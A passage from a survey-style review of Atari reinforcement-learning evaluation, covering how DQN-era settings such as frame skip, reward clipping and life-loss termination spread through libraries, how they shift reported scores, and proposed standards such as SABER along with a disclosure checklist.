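Toromanoff and colleagues trained without life-loss termination, which changes the calculation. In the earlier three-life example, wasting the first life reduced the discounted reward by only 0.10, because the next life started sooner. If that figure is roughly right for River Raid, then on every life but the last, shooting the container for a reward of 1 is the better choice even when the tank is almost empty. Without discounting, the same choice would lose 50 in reward.

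An agent might ignore fuel because its objective was altered or because it failed to learn. Retraining with a much longer horizon would help distinguish the two. If a competent agent still ignored fuel, discounting would no longer be a good explanation.

A similar case in Seaquest suggests that agents can make this kind of mistake without these settings. Most of the evolution runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues produced an agent that dived to the sea floor, fired left and right, and died when its oxygen ran out. These agents trained on the full, undiscounted game score across all their lives. According to the researchers, this easy policy scores so much better than random play that evolution rarely gets past it.

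### Does a setting belong to the agent or to the task?

Researchers who agree that a setting causes a behaviour may still disagree about whether anyone has done anything wrong. If the setting is part of the agent, it is a design choice, and the agent's score already reflects its benefits and drawbacks. But changing the setting changes the task if the setting is part of the task.

Machado and colleagues call the time scale on which an agent acts "an algorithmic choice", so researchers may pick their own frame skip as long as they count the skipped frames as training data. But they treat the number of lives left as game-specific information that a general agent should do without, and recommend ending episodes only when the game is over.

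This division follows a reasonable principle. An agent connected to an unmodified game could hold the joystick still for four frames, and it could clip or discount its rewards. The ALE gives it the life counter through a separate channel. However, the principle doesn't keep all game-specific knowledge out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, like Mnih and colleagues before them, chose the time scale for Space Invaders based on knowledge of the game, using a frame skip of 3 so that the lasers would be visible.

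Hessel and colleagues treat all these settings as inductive biases, meaning assumptions that researchers build into an agent. Clipping, discounting and life-loss termination shape the agent's objective, while action repetition and image processing shape its interface with the game. On this view, a frame skip of 4 is as much a built-in assumption as life-loss termination, because someone had to find out that 4 works well on Atari. Such assumptions are legitimate, but tuning them takes work that is easy to overlook, and they can make a learning method look more general than it is.

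Castro draws yet another boundary between the agent and the decision problem. He treats the discount factor as part of the agent, because the same algorithm run with two discount factors has two different best policies, and neither is clearly "better". But he discusses frame skipping, clipping and life-loss termination as part of how researchers define the decision problem. He also warns that software libraries make this boundary less clear, because they sit between the agent and the emulator and add their own options.

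These views lead to different rules for a fair comparison:

| View | What may differ between agents | What must be the same |
|---|---|---|
| Machado and colleagues: depends on the setting | frame skip, reward scaling, discount factor | game-over signal, number of emulator frames |
| Hessel and colleagues: all are built-in biases | any of the settings, if researchers count them as prior knowledge | the agent's settings when it moves to new tasks |
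| Castro: many define the problem | training discount factor | problem definition, evaluation discount factor |

The right way to compare agents also depends on what the researchers are claiming. To show that one complete agent outscores another, they can let each use its own frame skip and reward scaling, provided that both play the same game under the same limits. To show that a new learning rule is better, they have to give both agents the same settings, which can come from either agent. Otherwise, an agent might escape the Bank Heist loop because of a longer horizon rather than the new learning rule.

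## How the DQN settings became defaults in papers and software

Researchers who gave a new agent and an older one the same settings have usually taken those settings from DQN. They reused them from paper to paper because they needed to compare each new agent with published scores. Later, many people adopted the settings without choosing to, because they were on by default in the code they downloaded.

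### Where each setting came from

Reward clipping and life-loss termination began with DQN, but frame skipping and the frame cap did not. Machado and colleagues trace frame skipping to Naddaf's 2010 work. Castro notes that agents in the first ALE papers held each action for five frames and that DQN changed this to four. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues presented frame skipping as something earlier Atari agents did.

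*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* used a frame skip of 4 in every game except Space Invaders, where it used 3. The 2015 *Nature* version of DQN used 4 in every game and dealt with flicker by max-pooling. Early ALE agents had instead averaged the colours of two successive frames.

In the first ALE benchmark, episodes ended at game over and agents divided rewards by the first non-zero reward. DQN replaced this division with clipping in 2013, and in 2015 it also began ending training episodes when the agent lost a life. Mnih and colleagues had stressed in 2013 that their network learned only from the video, the rewards, the terminal signals and the set of possible actions. To detect lost lives, the 2015 version also read the number of remaining lives from the emulator.

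The frame cap started at five minutes in the early ALE work. EnvPool, a program that runs many copies of a game in parallel, now uses 30 minutes by default, and its *Atari* documentation page cites the 2018 Rainbow paper for that figure.

### Why later agents kept them

Machado and colleagues point out that testing an agent on the ALE takes so much computation that researchers rarely rerun older methods. At the usual budget of 200 million frames per game, one run over 57 games covers about six years of play at the console's normal speed. Copying an older agent's scores from its paper takes much less computation, but the comparison is fair only if the new agent trains under the same settings.

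Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Pop-Art with an agent trained on clipped rewards, whose scores they took from an earlier paper. If they had also changed the life-loss rule or the frame skip, they couldn't have attributed any of the difference in scores to Pop-Art.

Double DQN kept life-loss termination, as did prioritized replay, a version of DQN that learns more often from experiences with large errors. Rainbow combined both methods and kept the rule, so Toromanoff and colleagues had to switch it off when they retrained Rainbow. The published scores of Rainbow and IQN were also measured under the 30-minute cap.

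Agents that weren't based on DQN often ended episodes at game over, as the first benchmark had. Machado and colleagues list examples of both practices. The papers that ended episodes at a lost life mostly extended DQN, while those that ended them at game over include work on neuroevolution and linear value estimates. This suggests that researchers mostly copied the rule from the agent they were extending, rather than each deciding it was better.

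### The wrapper chain in OpenAI Baselines

OpenAI Baselines, a collection of reference code for reinforcement learning algorithms, put the DQN settings into reusable wrappers. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) goes through the code that Baselines uses to train PPO. It lists nine details specific to Atari, and eight of them are preprocessing. Seven of those eight are wrappers, listed here from the one closest to the emulator outwards:

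| Wrapper | What it changes |
|---|---|
| NoopResetEnv | starts each game with a random number of "do nothing" actions, up to 30 |
| MaxAndSkipEnv | repeats each action for four frames, adds up the rewards and merges the last two images |
| EpisodicLifeEnv | reports the end of an episode when the player loses a life |
| FireResetEnv | presses fire after a reset |
| WarpFrame | converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels |
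| ClipRewardEnv | replaces each reward with its sign |
| FrameStack | gives the agent the last four images together |

The post traces most of these wrappers to passages in the 2015 DQN paper but reports finding no source in the literature for FireResetEnv. According to conversations that the post calls anecdotal, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where that wrapper came from. At least one part of the usual set-up therefore seems to have spread through code alone.

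The order of the wrappers matters when the player loses a life. EpisodicLifeEnv signals that the episode has ended, so the training program calls reset. The call goes first to FireResetEnv, which passes it inwards to EpisodicLifeEnv. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* (version 2.7.1), if the game isn't over, EpisodicLifeEnv sends a single "do nothing" action instead of resetting it. This action lasts four frames because it passes through the frame-skip wrapper, and EpisodicLifeEnv discards any points from those frames. FireResetEnv then presses fire, and the agent continues with its next life.

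This is the flag without a reset, as in DQN. The request never reaches NoopResetEnv, so only new games get a random start.

When life-loss termination is off, losing a life doesn't by itself trigger a reset, so FireResetEnv doesn't press fire and the agent has to restart play itself.

The documentation describes FireResetEnv as a wrapper for games that stay frozen until the player fires, but Stable-Baselines3 adds it to every game whose action list includes fire. In a shooting game that starts by itself, the wrapper makes the agent's first move for it.

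The wrapper chain can also cause mistakes in evaluation. Adding up the rewards from the last wrapper gives the number of point gains minus the number of point losses in a single life, not the raw score. To get the raw score, researchers have to record points before the clipping wrapper and add them up until the whole game ends. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation warns that the fake reset can confuse people testing agents, and advises them to turn off life-loss termination if they need every reset to start a new game.

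### How other libraries inherited the chain

Stable-Baselines3 uses wrappers with the same names in the same order, but handles frame stacking separately. Its note on EpisodicLifeEnv, the wrapper that ends an episode when a life is lost, reads "Done by DeepMind for the DQN and co. since it helps value estimation." OpenRL, another reinforcement learning library, has the same wrappers and repeats that note. In pytorch_seed_rl, the function `wrap_deepmind` applies most of these wrappers, and by default it clips rewards and ends episodes at a lost life.

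CleanRL, a library that puts each algorithm in a single file, uses the wrappers from Stable-Baselines3. EnvPool implements them in C++ for speed and applies them in the same order. The ALE now includes its own vectorized environment, which runs many games at once. Delfosse and colleagues describe it as a variation of EnvPool.

Some of this copying was deliberate. The ICLR Blog Track post includes EpisodicLifeEnv because it aims to reproduce earlier results faithfully, even though it mentions both the evidence that the wrapper can hurt performance and Machado and colleagues' advice not to use it. Including the wrapper makes sense for checking a PPO implementation against old scores, but readers who start new work from the resulting code get it too.

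Gymnasium's Atari wrapper, by contrast, leaves life-loss termination off by default. According to its source code, the wrapper follows the guidelines of Machado and colleagues, who recommended ending episodes only at game over. But the usage example in Gymnasium's documentation turns life-loss termination on, so anyone who copies the example overrides the default.

### Current defaults

The libraries now agree on frame skip but not on clipping or life-loss termination:

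| Software | Version or date | Frame skip | Reward clipping | Life-loss termination | Frame cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium's Atari wrapper | 1.0.0a1 | 4 | not included | off | left to the environment |
| Dopamine | October 2025, from Castro | 4 | on | off | not in Castro's list |
| CleanRL | October 2025, from Castro | 4 | on | on | left to the environment |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 2.7.1 | 4 | on | on | left to the environment |
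| EnvPool | June 2026 | 4 | off | off | 108,000 frames |
| ALE vectorized environment | 0.11.0; clipping from July 2026 | 4 | on | off | 108,000 frames |

If a wrapper leaves the frame cap to the environment, the cap depends on how the user creates the game. Castro gives the ALE's default as 108,000 frames.

In October 2025, Castro reported that life-loss termination was off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Stable-Baselines3's code and documentation still match that report, as does an October 2026 description of CleanRL's PPO settings by Delfosse and colleagues. Gymnasium's 1.0.0a1 code also matches, although that version predates the report. For Dopamine, the evidence is Castro's own list. CleanRL uses Stable-Baselines3's wrappers, so the two libraries that turn the rule on are not independent examples.

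Castro's list misleadingly shows reward clipping as enabled in Gymnasium. Gymnasium's Atari wrapper has no clipping option, so users must add a separate wrapper, ClipReward, which is documented in Farama Foundation's *List of Wrappers*. A researcher who relied on Castro's list could believe that an agent had trained on clipped rewards when it had trained on raw points.

Options with the same name can also do different things. In EnvPool, `episodic_life` ends the learner's episode when a life is lost but lets the game continue. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* calls that behaviour `life_loss_info` and contrasts it with `episodic_life`. The contrast implies that `episodic_life` in the ALE's vectorized environment also resets the game. According to the guide, users must report `life_loss_info` if they use it, because it significantly affects training. A paper that reports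 only "episodic life" could mean either procedure.

The frame cap has a similar problem with units. EnvPool's `max_episode_steps` counts decisions and defaults to 27,000. The option of the same name in version 0.11.0 of the ALE's vectorized environment defaults to 108,000 and counts frames, according to the Farama Foundation's guide to that version. Copying EnvPool's default to the ALE would therefore end games after seven and a half minutes, while copying the ALE's default to EnvPool would let them run for two hours.

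Defaults for sticky actions also differ. Castro lists the ALE's default probability as 25%, but the vectorized environment in ALE version 0.11.0 has them off by default, as do EnvPool and Stable-Baselines3. EnvPool uses names such as `Pong-v5`, although according to its documentation the settings follow Gym's older v4 games, not v5. A reader therefore can't tell from the name alone whether the game was deterministic.

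Papers need to give software version numbers as well as settings, because the same setting may behave differently across versions. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, version 0.11.1, released in May 2025, made the vectorized environment end an episode when a life is lost if `episodic_life` is on. The fix implies that the option didn't work properly in 0.11.0, so an agent trained with that version could have played under a different rule from the one in its configuration file.

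### What papers from 2026 use and report

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. To check that agents learn about equally well in the new games and the originals, they trained PPO on both with CleanRL's settings. Using the same settings made it more likely that any difference in the results came from the games rather than the training. But it also meant that the new games were used with reward clipping and life-loss termination from the start.

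Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of eight agents to play the same game well in different ways. They tested the method on Boxing, Asterix, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. The two papers report these settings:

| | *JAXtari* | Hedayatian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | 4 | 4 |
| Training reward | clipped to −1, 0 or 1 | clipped to −1, 0 or 1 |
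| Lost life | ends the episode | ends the episode for one of two value estimates |
| Sticky actions | off | 25%, in training and evaluation |
| Frame cap | not in its list of settings | 108,000 frames |

In the second paper, Hedayatian and colleagues used EnvPool, which has clipping, life-loss termination and sticky actions off by default, so their settings can't simply be software defaults. They took sticky actions from Machado and colleagues but didn't follow them in ending episodes only at game over. They cite the CleanRL paper for their standard PPO settings.

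Their agents also handle a lost life in two ways. Each agent has one value estimate for the game's reward and another for its style of play, such as how deep it swims in Seaquest. Losing a life ends the episode for the first estimate, but the second continues until the whole game ends because the researchers measure style over full games, which last several thousand decisions. The paper states both rules and specifies that its scores are raw points from whole games, so readers can tell what each part of the agent was learning and how that differs from the score.

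Nearly everyone uses a frame skip of 4, so *Optimistic Policy Regularization* could describe its skip of 16 as a deviation. Sticky actions have no such common setting. *JAXtari* and Hedayatian and colleagues both call their preprocessing standard, and both include Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, but *JAXtari* trained on deterministic emulator games and Hedayatian and colleagues trained on games with random action repeats.

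## How much the settings move reported scores, and the standards proposed

By 2017, researchers were already using different protocols under the same name. Machado and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers that used the ALE and found that each difference might be "individually benign", but that researchers often ignored the differences when they compared results. To avoid rerunning competing methods, researchers compared their new scores with old ones obtained under other protocols.

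### A common protocol

Machado and colleagues proposed one set of rules for everyone:

| | Practices in use | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| End of a training episode | game over, or each lost life | game over only |
| Randomness | none, random starts, random frame skips and others | sticky actions with probability 0.25 |
| Actions | only those that have an effect in the game, or all 18 | all 18 |
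| Amount of training | episodes or frames | frames, including skipped ones |
| Games for tuning hyperparameters | a few, all, or each game separately | a few training games, kept apart from the test games |
| Reported score | final policy, best policy, or an average over all of training | average of the last 100 training episodes, at several points |

The case for sticky actions rests on an agent called the Brute, which exploits the fact that the original ALE is deterministic. It records the histories of play it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries something else at random. Under a different evaluation protocol, an earlier test had found that the Brute outscored the best learning agent of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues trained it and DQN for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions:

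| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions ruin a memorized sequence but hardly disturb an agent that reacts to the screen. At the usual probability of 0.25, a new action starts a third of a frame late on average. With a frame skip of 4, it misses all four frames only once in 256 decisions. But the chance that 20 consecutive changes of action all start on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

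The last row of the recommendations concerns which score to report. The 2015 DQN paper tested the agent regularly during training and reported the score of the best version, as did many later papers. This hides instability. In Centipede, an agent with a linear value estimate reached a high score early and then could no longer reach it, yet its best score looks better than that of the steadier DQN. Picking the highest of many noisy test scores also inflates the result. If an agent's true average stays at 100 throughout training and each of 200 test scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 127. Retesting the chosen version removes this inflation but still hides the instability.

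Machado and colleagues make no recommendation about frame caps or reward clipping. They ran their own benchmark with a five-minute cap, and Toromanoff and colleagues criticize the lack of a recommendation on caps. Machado and colleagues describe clipping as one of several ways to bring rewards to a similar scale. Two agents can therefore follow every rule in the table while one learns from points and the other only from their signs.

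### Old agents under the new rules

Toromanoff and colleagues measured what these rules do to a strong agent's scores. They retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives. They kept the original 30-minute evaluation and compared record-normalized scores after 200 million frames:

| | Original Rainbow | Rainbow under the recommended rules |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.20% | 2.61% |
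| Mean | 24.10% | 17.09% |
| Games above the human record | 2 | 1 |

The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, while the gap between DQN and Rainbow under matching rules is about 1.8 points. Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that differences in training procedure can affect scores as much as differences between algorithms.

The two gaps differ more in relative terms. The DQN comparison used a five-minute limit, at which Rainbow's median is 2.35%, so DQN's must be about 0.55%. Rainbow's score is therefore more than four times DQN's, while the old rules raised Rainbow's score by a factor of 1.6. A factor of 1.6 can easily reverse the order of two agents of similar strength, but it wouldn't raise DQN's score to Rainbow's.

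The drop can't be attributed to any single setting, because three of them changed together. The scoring method also changed, from the best policy's score to an average during training, and the code was a new implementation, which the researchers had checked against the original on some games. The DQN results above suggest that sticky actions alone may have little effect, but those results cover only five games, and Rainbow may have relied on determinism more than DQN did.

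The evidence also comes mostly from single runs, because training on one game took almost a week on one graphics processor (GPU). On the 14 games with five runs, the median varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. A drop of 1.59 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the 14 games weren't a random sample because the researchers left out some very easy or very hard ones.

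Aitchison and Sweetser provide a cleaner comparison, because they used the same code and the same scoring under both sets of rules. Their "easy" settings end episodes at a lost life, offer only the actions that matter in each game and leave out sticky actions. Their "hard" settings reverse all three. Both used unclipped rewards and a 30-minute cap. The median human-normalized scores over 57 games were:

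| | Easy | Hard | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 224% | 155% | −31% |
| DNA | 311% | 207% | −33% |
| Rainbow, published score | 223% | – | – |

These are also single runs, but DNA and PPO each lost about a third of their median score, and Rainbow had lost 38% of its record-normalized median. DNA beats PPO under both the easy and the hard settings, but a researcher who tested DNA under the hard settings and copied PPO's score from the easy ones would conclude that PPO was better, by 224% to 207%. DNA would also appear to lose to Rainbow, which it beats comfortably under the easy settings.

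Separating the effects of the three settings would require training eight versions of an agent, one for each combination. With an agent as slow as the Rainbow of 2019, this would have taken about eight years of GPU time. DNA trains in about four GPU hours per game, so eight versions on 57 games would take about 76 days on one GPU, or 19 days on the four-GPU machine that Aitchison and Sweetser used.

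### SABER

Toromanoff and colleagues turned the recommendations into a named standard, SABER (Standardized Atari BEnchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms), and added rules for long games:

| | SABER rule |
|---|---|
| Sticky actions | probability 0.25 |
| Information about lives | not allowed |
| Actions | all 18 |
| Longest time without reward | 5 minutes (18,000 frames) |
| Longest episode | unlimited, in practice 100 hours |
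| Start of each game | same state, different random seed |
| Reported score | mean of 100 consecutive training episodes, at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames |
| Reference human | world record holder |

The game rules apply in both training and testing. Toromanoff and colleagues chose this because Go-Explore, an agent designed for games with rare rewards, had recently set a record in Montezuma's Revenge by training without randomness. They argue that a general agent should train under the same conditions it will perform under, as in most realistic tasks.

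SABER doesn't regulate most of the other DQN settings. The researchers took these from the papers that introduced Rainbow and IQN, including a frame skip of 4, greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels and rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. They recommend replacing clipping with Pop-Art or the compression proposed by Pohlen and colleagues, but SABER requires neither. Two agents scored on the same task under SABER may therefore have trained on different objectives.

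Later agents have beaten the human record in more games than Rainbow-IQN, which did so in only four in the 2019 paper. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of each game and practises inside it. With sticky actions and the same 200 million frames, it beat the record in at least eight games, among them Assault, Robotank, Star Gunner and Time Pilot. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports 24 records broken within a billion frames, five times the usual 200 million. Its agent's mean human-normalized score was 10,078%, while the human records average about 99,300% because a few of them are enormous.

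Such counts depend on how long the agent may play. The DreamerV3 paper gives a maximum Atari episode length of 432,000 environment steps, which is two hours if each step is one frame. The paper on its predecessor, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), gives a limit of 108,000 steps, or 30 minutes. In Atlantis, DreamerV3 scored 1.55 million points, nearly twice the score that the C51 erratum describes as close to the maximum for 30 minutes. Either a longer limit or faster scoring would explain the difference.

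### Tables that still mix rules

The name SABER has since come to mean only the score, without the rules. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) includes a table of "SABER" scores for about a dozen agents, compiled from the papers that introduced them. Rainbow's scores come from its original paper, which ended training episodes when the agent lost a life. DreamerV2's come from a paper that used sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives. Dividing both by the human record puts them on one scale, but the agents still had different tasks.

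The reference scores can differ as well. In Atlantis, random play scores 12,850 points in the DreamerV3 paper and 22,188 in that of Toromanoff and colleagues, while the human tester has about 29,028 in both. Under the hard settings of Aitchison and Sweetser, PPO scored 816,033 points there. Its human-normalized score is

$$\frac{816{,}033 - 12{,}850}{29{,}028 - 12{,}850} \approx 4{,}965\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{816{,}033 - 22{,}188}{29{,}028 - 22{,}188} \approx 11{,}606\%$$

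Changing this one number would raise a 57-game mean by about 117 percentage points, even though the agent plays no differently. The record-normalized score would fall only from 7.6% to 7.5%, because the record is so far above both.

Researchers have adopted the recommended rules unevenly. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) trains and tests on 57 games with sticky actions, all 18 actions and episodes that end only at game over. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses the same three rules, but notes that most research with sticky actions still gives agents the reduced action set, which should make the games easier. Castro gives the example of Phoenix, where the reduced set has only 8 of the 18 actions. He trained DQN with both sets and found that the choice can have a large effect on scores. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, the reduced set for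 some games also differs between versions of the ALE, which once kept a researcher from reproducing a published result in Breakout.

It is hard to align settings before a comparison without also changing the agents being compared. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) uses DreamerV3 as a baseline. By default, DreamerV3 sees sharper images than the paper's other baseline, has all 18 actions and discounts future rewards less. For the comparison, the paper reduces the images to 80 by 80 pixels, gives DreamerV3 the smaller action sets and lowers its discount factor to 0.99. The first two changes make the tasks more alike, but the third shortens DreamerV3's horizon from 333 decisions to 100, which is less than its designers intended.

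### Two hours of play

Episode rules could matter even more on Atari 100k, where an agent has just under two hours of play to learn each of 26 games. That is fewer than four full-length episodes of 30 minutes each. An agent that survives for a long time could spend most of that time in a few similar positions, and ending episodes early would let it start over much more often.

EfficientZero, the agent in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first to beat the human tester on this benchmark in both mean (190%) and median (116%) score. The DreamerV3 paper acknowledges that EfficientZero scores best on the benchmark but notes that it resets levels early to make its experience more varied, "making a comparison difficult". DreamerV3 used the benchmark's original setup, and its paper claims first place only among methods other than EfficientZero.

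It is unknown how much of EfficientZero's lead comes from the resets, because finding out would require running it without them. They could plausibly help a lot, since an agent with two hours of experience rarely gets far into a game. It loses little by missing the later stages and gains practice in the part where it scores most of its points.

*MuDreamer* (2024) lists EfficientZero and DreamerV3 in one table of Atari 100k scores. The table separates agents that search ahead from those that don't, but its columns don't show that these two agents also trained under different episode rules, so readers can easily miss the difference.

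Differences in tuning have also misled researchers on this benchmark. According to Castro, the paper that introduced Atari 100k reported that its agent, SimPLe, beat Rainbow. Other researchers had shown a year before that paper's final publication that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

### Disclosing the settings instead of fixing them

Castro doesn't prescribe a set of rules. He argues that researchers should state exactly which problem their code poses, and makes six recommendations:

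1. Explain how the code maps to the formal decision problem, including its states, actions, rewards and episode ends.
2. Report the discount factors used in training and in evaluation, and use the same evaluation discount for every agent in a comparison.
3. State the length of the experiment and why it suits the question.
4. Name the games used for tuning and those used for testing, and preferably keep the two sets separate.
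5. Put less weight on averages over games and more on results for each game.
6. Prefer benchmarks that are well understood, varied, easy to extend and free of the experimenter's own bias.

The fifth recommendation has experimental support. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, with five runs per game, and which one ranked higher sometimes depended on the subset. Two papers that test on different games can therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both follow every rule about lives and sticky actions.

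Results for single games are noisier than averages, though. If two agents are equally good and a researcher tests for a difference in each of 57 games at the usual 5% level, about three games will show one by chance. *AtariBench* corrects its significance tests for the number of games. It also uses three tests to check whether each game can distinguish between models, such as whether the best model clearly beats random play. Of its 20 games, 18 passed at least two of these tests and the other two passed one.

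When papers report all their settings, readers can see which scores aren't comparable, but they still lack the runs needed to compare the agents under the same settings. A shared standard solves this only for the settings it covers, and SABER doesn't cover clipping or the discount factor. A standard can also be unsuitable for a particular study. *AtariBench* turns sticky actions off to remove randomness, which is reasonable because the vision-language models it tests play ten short runs without training on the game, so they have little chance to memorize a sequence of actions the way the Brute does.

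### The case for keeping the old settings

Researchers need to compare new agents with published scores. That need helped spread the DQN settings, and it is also a serious argument for keeping them. Aitchison and Sweetser ran their easy settings to allow this comparison.

But the old rules keep results comparable with earlier ones only if a paper copies all of them. The easy settings still differ from Rainbow's, because neither PPO nor DNA clipped rewards. Aitchison and Sweetser also added a progress bar to the image, showing the agent how much time had passed, and a penalty for repeating one action more than 100 times. They added the penalty because agents sometimes stalled the game until time ran out, for instance by not restarting Breakout after losing a life. They disclose all of this, so readers can judge how close the match is.

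The argument from computing time has also weakened. Aitchison and Sweetser estimate that Rainbow takes 240 GPU hours per game and their PPO takes three, though on different hardware. At those rates, 57 games take about a year and a half of GPU time for Rainbow and a week for PPO. A researcher with a fast agent can run it under both sets of rules, using the old one to compare with published scores and the new one to compare with current work. Some double reporting takes almost no extra computing time. Toromanoff and colleagues recorded scores at 5 and 30 minutes while their agents played on, so they could compare the same training runs with two generations of papers.

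### A disclosure checklist

The same need arises outside Atari. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, asks evaluations of game-playing models to state the software versions, the observations and actions available, the randomization and the number of retries. For an Atari agent, the evidence supports disclosing the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Software | versions of the emulator and libraries, and the code itself |
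| Rewards | raw, clipped or rescaled, plus any added bonus or penalty |
| Lost lives | game reset, terminal flag only, or ignored, and whether a wrapper presses fire |
| Frame skip | total emulator frames per decision, counting every layer of software |
| Time limit | length in frames, for training and for testing, and whether the learner treats it as termination or truncation |
| Discount factor | value in training and in evaluation |
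| Randomness and actions | probability of sticky actions, random starts, and full or reduced action set |
| Training budget | emulator frames and agent decisions |
| Scores | raw points for each game, number of runs, and whether they come from the best, the final or the training policy |
| Normalization | the random and human reference scores |
| Copied scores | for each rival, every item above that differs |
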